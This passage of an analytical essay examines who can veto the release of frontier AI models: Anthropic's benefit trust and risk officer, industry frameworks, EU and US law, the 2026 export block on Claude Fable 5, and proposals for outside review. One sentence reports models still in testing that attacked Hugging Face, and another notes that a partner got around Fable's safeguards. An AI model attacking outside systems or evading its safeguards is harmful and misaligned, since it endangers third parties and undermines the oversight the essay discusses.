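A supermajority of shareholders can also terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed, a provision that EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* calls a "kill switch". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of votes for such matters, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the executives the trust oversees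 hold much of the power to abolish it.

### The Ben & Jerry's argument

People usually worry that bodies like the trust will do too little, because they have no financial incentive to pursue the mission and face pressure to give way from founders, investors and employees who own shares. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper that EIN Presswire summarises, accepts this but argues that they may also do too much and damage their mission as a result.

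Its main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Counterboycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

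The paper treats OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a second case. It predicts that Anthropic will avoid a third case because the trustees know that investors can remove them.

Two cases are very little evidence, and the OpenAI one is doubtful. The paper suggests that the directors acted partly for safety reasons, which WilmerHale's review contradicts, and that they may have left OpenAI less safe. Both interventions were far more drastic than holding back one model. A trust that refused to approve a Risk Report would cost Anthropic money, but the company could fix the problem and try again.

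The kill switch discourages good interventions as well as bad ones. Under the formula used for OpenAI's directors, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the trust's directors would block a release if they thought the probability that it was safe was below 0.9. If a confrontation counts as a loss of 1 for them, that threshold falls to 0.8, and they would let through models they thought had up to a 20% chance of being unsafe. If they expected shareholders to abolish the trust after one block, they might sensibly save that block for the worst case, and by then it could be too late.

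Others have doubted the trust for the opposite reason. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive on public-interest grounds and win in court, but still didn't expect the trust to be a meaningful check. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, told TheWrap that she could imagine an OpenAI-style crisis happening at Anthropic too.

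The trust seems more likely to do too little than too much, because it depends on the consent of the people it oversees. That makes the officer's independence more important, since the officer sees each decision before the trust does.

### The decisions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The scaling policy didn't require this, because none of its danger thresholds covered cyber-attacks. But a version of the policy that took effect on 2 April had made clearer that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. The company doesn't appear to have published what the officer, the board or the trust recommended.

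On 30 November Amodei announced several more holds. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and he wrote that the company would delay it further if progress on safety and security wasn't satisfactory by then. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards for more capable systems, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

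Amodei said the training delay was meant to protect the company's technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. He described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

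These decisions suggest that Anthropic may still slow down alone, despite dropping the pledge. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock market filing that the company would pace its development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks without waiting for its competitors. That is a short delay, however, and Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

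We can learn almost nothing about the officer's veto from the November decisions. Amodei announced them himself, and because release requires two approvals, the chief executive can hold back a model without anyone's consent. The veto would be tested if he wanted to release a model and the officer refused. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed such a case.

### Decider or challenger?

On paper the officer shares the decision and probably has a veto, but in practice the officer can argue against a release and may need the chief executive's cooperation to stop it. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer, and it still has no rule for a disagreement.

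It doesn't name the officer either. In another post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz lists the "CSO", the chief executive, the board and the trust as having a veto. If he means the chief science officer, the second approver is Kaplan, who publicly defended dropping the pledge to pause.

Kaplan is also a co-founder, so he would be harder to push out than an ordinary employee, and his vote among the founders counts as much as Amodei's. But the two have worked together for years and have almost the same financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan and 245 million for Amodei. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so personal wealth may not be the main problem. Two people who built a company together are likely to share beliefs about why it should succeed, and those beliefs could lead them to the same mistakes.

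An independent officer would need more protection than the policy now gives. The directors whom the trust elects could appoint the officer and have the sole power to remove them. Under a written rule, any refusal by the officer should count as a hold, and the disagreement should go to the board within a few days. The officer would also need a testing team that doesn't report to the chief executive, and should record a verdict before hearing the chief executive's. An outsider might act more freely than a co-founder but would know less about the models, and so would rely even more on the testing team.

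Anthropic could also publish how often the two approvers disagree. If each is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, they should agree on 68% of models, and they would agree on ten in a row only about 2% of the time. Such a run wouldn't prove that the officer was copying the chief executive, since clear evidence or a shared flaw in the tests could also produce it, but it would give the board good reason to ask. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer would have to propose any of these changes themselves, even though the changes would affect them. The board approves amendments in consultation with the trust.

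## Giving a veto to someone outside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic at least name the people who approve a release. Other developers' published policies are often vaguer, and no company's policy binds its competitors. Both problems are reasons to consider letting someone outside the company block a release.

### What companies put in writing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, a research organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for risk governance ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%.

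Only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, described a full management committee for AI risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, but the study left unclear whether the officer makes decisions or only challenges those who do. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver were the only two to score well on oversight by a board committee.

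The policies were better on release procedures, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. But for significant steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", and the study found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Some policies have become less specific. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might review a decision, while its replacement mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

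These scores measure only documents, and a company may have a strong veto that it never wrote down, or ignore one that it did. Still, an employee who thinks managers have skipped a veto can't prove it if no document grants one. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's high marks deserve some caution. The study also found that none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which would be a serious problem for any outsider who had to rely on those findings to decide.

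### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer fixed its internal rules, the public would still be exposed to whichever developer made the worst mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if they all mean well. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create a dangerous airborne virus and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

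Suppose five developers have equally harmful models, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging its own model as safe. The chance that at least one releases is

$$1-0.95^5=0.226,$$

or about 23%. With ten developers it is 40%. To bring the figure for five developers back to 5%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%.

A thoughtful developer could allow for this. Suppose the five models share a possible danger, the prior odds of safety are even, and each developer runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time. A developer whose test says "safe" puts the odds of safety at 4 to 1. But if any of the other four releases its model, the danger reaches the public anyway, so the developer's own decision matters only when all four hold back. If they hold back because their tests all said "unsafe", those results alone put the odds of safety at 1 to 256, and the developer's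 own result raises them only to 1 to 64. It should therefore hold back too. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group would decide. Companies have a strong reason to ignore that advice, because releasing a model is most profitable when nobody else has released one.

An outside veto that covers every developer would help more. If an outside reviewer catches 80% of unsafe models, and its mistakes are independent of the companies', the chance of at least one harmful release falls from 23% to about 5%. If the reviewer has authority over only three of the five developers, the chance falls to 12%.

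Developers are likely to make the same mistakes because they use similar tests, so the 23% is probably too high. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the figure would be 5%. But their decisions can also influence one another. Stelling and colleagues point out that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company relaxes its standards, the baseline can drop for the rest. The first bad release might then make the next one easier to justify.

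### When anyone can block

Adding more veto holders creates the opposite problem. If a safe model needs approval from five bodies, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as dangerous, at least one will block it 23% of the time. If three bodies each wrongly block 20% of safe models, again independently, together they would block nearly half. A developer that sells worldwide could easily need approval from that many governments, in addition to its own internal reviewers.

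A single outside veto is easier to justify. Let $u$ be the share of company-approved models that are actually unsafe, $d$ the share of those that the outsider catches, and $b$ the share of safe models that the outsider wrongly blocks. The veto reduces the average loss if

$$\frac{u}{1-u}>\frac{b}{d}\times\frac{g}{L}.$$

An outsider with a veto might catch 80% of unsafe models and block 20% of safe ones. If releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, that veto is worth having when more than about one in 37 approved models is unsafe. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in 400.

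Nobody knows how many unsafe models companies would approve, but the formula explains why a company and the public can reasonably disagree about an outside veto. The company may count only its own losses, while an accident could harm millions of people who have never been its customers.

### Who can block a release now

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so this power is closer to an override than to a required sign-off, and it may come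 too late for downloadable models.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and to proceed only if they find those risks acceptable. Assigning these responsibilities should make it harder to leave roles vague, but the company still decides whether the risks are acceptable.

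The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which gives officials information they may need before they can use their power to block. But that information can fail to reach them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be partly responsible.

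American law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei lists among the transparency laws Anthropic supported, provides for audits. An audit can expose a weak safety process, but it doesn't by itself stop a release.

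An order President Trump signed in early June 2026 asks developers only for voluntary access to their models and requires no approval before deployment, 杨 reports in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to follow it.

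| Arrangement | Can an outsider use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|
| European Commission's powers under the AI Act | Yes, within the EU and usually after the release |
| EU code of practice | No, the company judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU incident reports | No, they inform officials |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework |
| Illinois' audits | No, they inform |
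| White House accord | No, it is voluntary |
| US export controls | Yes, for foreign users |

British officials have only a promise from OpenAI and Anthropic. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both companies told a parliamentary committee they would act on a warning from the security services or the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both companies added that they can't always switch off a model that another firm hosts. Any outside veto will have the same gap unless it also covers the hosting firms.

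### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The last row of the table comes from a real case. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access. The order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

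The government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Late in June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal.

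The episode shows that a government can block a frontier model within hours, using a law that wasn't written for release decisions. The order may have prevented serious harm if Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw during those weeks, but if the flaw was minor, customers lost access for no good reason. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the block was right, and the officials can't build a record of how accurate their decisions are.

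The block also influenced OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it followed a similar government request to start with a small group of partners, but warned that this "should not become the long-term default". A request from an official who has just shut down a competitor's model is hard to treat as optional. The government may therefore have had a veto over OpenAI's release too, although no law or order gave it one.

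### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on limiting advanced AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes two that would let the government block a model. Under the first, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the second, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

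These two powers place the burden of proof differently. The first requires someone to show that a particular model is too dangerous. The second could make a hold the default, so that a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. As with Challenger, this difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, so a law that included only the first power would be much weaker than one that included both.

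The second power would also apply before release, so it could cover models still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei would also make companies assess the risks of training and using models internally, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. A state could then act if federal officials were too lenient, but several states with their own vetoes could recreate the problem of too many people who can say no.

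Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, proposing a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to InfoCom, he argued that voluntary commitments aren't enough because a single company that abandons them can endanger the public. That risk is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Like Amodei's second power, this would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the essay presents its ideas as shared industry standards and names no body to enforce them, so a developer that thought its safeguards were adequate could go ahead even if everyone else disagreed.

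NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. An outside regulator might welcome a number, which is harder to argue about than "severe" or "acceptable". But perplexity depends on the text used, so the regulator would have to test every developer's model on the same unseen text. Perplexity also measures general ability, not danger, so it may be better for deciding when a review should start than how it should end.

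Critics think both companies ask for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. For such systems, a ban amounts to an approval threshold of 1. It removes the risk of a lenient official but also prevents approval of a system that later evidence shows to be safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so a law that only made its competitors copy them wouldn't satisfy him.

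### A private board with binding decisions

A company could also give up its final say by contract, without waiting for a law. Meta did something like this with its Oversight Board, launched in 2019, which can order it to restore or remove particular posts. Two members of that board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend similar bodies for AI companies. They list several protections:

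- funding that the company can't take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit and a duty to act within it
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic lack most of these. Yoshino and Lemos note that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement that isn't public. A trustee whose term is about to end may hesitate to challenge the company.

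Yoshino and Lemos report that their board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about a veto over AI models. A decision about one post has very little effect on Meta's business. The board's policy recommendations can have a larger effect, but Meta may refuse them. Blocking a flagship AI model would hurt a company's business far more, so Meta's obedience in 200 decisions about posts doesn't show whether a company would obey that veto.

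Reviewing a model also requires testers, computing power and access to the company's systems, whereas a disputed post only has to be read. The Oversight Board's binding orders concern posts that users or Meta have already put up or taken down, while a release board has to act before a model is released. And a board that covers one company has no power over the other four in the earlier example. Several developers could agree to use the same board, but the least cautious developer has the least reason to join.

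### Capture and political misuse

The value of an outside veto depends on who holds it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticises an earlier White House plan for a review that companies would help design and that might not block any models. She notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The companies have most of the people and computers capable of testing frontier models, so officials may depend on the firms they are supposed to judge.

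If capture led the reviewer to approve half of all models without examining them, the reviewer would catch 40% of unsafe models instead of 80%, and block 10% of safe ones instead of 20%. The ratio $b/d$ would stay the same, so the veto would be worth having in the same circumstances, but it would do half as much good. Real capture would probably be worse, because a company would push hardest for the models that a careful reviewer might reject. Companies might also relax their own checks if they could point to an official approval.

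Hatheway's remedy is a network of independent research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. It fits the theorem on the most-demanding decider, which favours someone who is hard to satisfy and able to investigate.

An outside veto could also be misused for political ends. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator, and no way to keep officials in line, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The events of 2026 give this objection some force. In March, three months before the order on Fable, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was challenging him in court. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, and the government did cite a specific flaw. But outsiders have good reason to want an explanation when an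 administration holds back the products of a company it is fighting in court.

If the reviewer in the earlier example also blocked 10% of models at random for political reasons, the veto would be worth having only if more than one in 27 approved models was unsafe, rather than one in 37. Occasional misuse therefore weakens the case for an outside veto but doesn't defeat it. Misuse aimed at particular companies could do more damage, because a developer that fears losing its approval may stop criticising the government or agree to demands unrelated to safety.

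Several safeguards would reduce this risk. The law could require written reasons, limit the grounds for a block to safety, make each block expire unless the agency renews it, and allow a quick appeal to a court. Courts would offer only partial protection. In the dispute over the supply chain label, an appeals court refused to suspend the label, while another federal judge paused it. A company might also win its case long after a competitor had taken its customers. Limiting the agency to a veto would also help, because officials could then hold back a model but never force a company to release one.

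### Delay and the advantage to incumbents

Delay reduces the benefit of a safe model even if the reviewer eventually approves it. Suppose a model stays at the frontier for six months and its benefits arrive evenly over that time. A 19-day block, as with Fable, would remove about 10% of the benefit. If every safe model had to wait 60 days for approval, the public would lose a third of the benefit, compared with a fifth if a reviewer decided instantly but wrongly blocked one safe model in five.

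An agency can avoid much of this by working alongside the company. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal would have access similar to an employee's, so they could start before the final model was ready. A deadline would also help, but the law has to specify what happens when the agency misses it. If the release then goes ahead, a company can get its model released by overwhelming an understaffed agency, but if the hold continues, officials can block a model by doing nothing. For the most dangerous capabilities, continuing the hold seems better, provided that somebody has to defend it publicly.

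Delay could also help China catch up. Trump has used this risk to argue for lighter rules, and critics said the block on Fable gave Chinese developers valuable time. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a delay of a few weeks would not erase it, but repeated delays might. He proposes tighter export controls on chips and equipment, which may protect the lead but would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a harmful model. Preventing that would require an agreement between countries. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a framework with independent oversight of advanced models, Business Standard reports. It would be much harder for them to agree to give an international body a veto, since each government would have to accept that others could hold back its companies.

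The last objection is that the largest companies would benefit. Le Pogam argues that rules suited to firms with many lawyers let those firms write the rules and keep new competitors out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself.

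Anthropic's interest is a good reason to keep it from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. A drug company may benefit from approval requirements that keep out weaker rivals, and those requirements can still make patients safer. The law could apply only to models above a high capability threshold, so that most small companies would never need approval. Public money could pay for the tests so that a new competitor wouldn't have to. A newcomer whose model reached the threshold would have to meet the same standard as everyone else. Exempting it because it is small would bring back the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful model is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.
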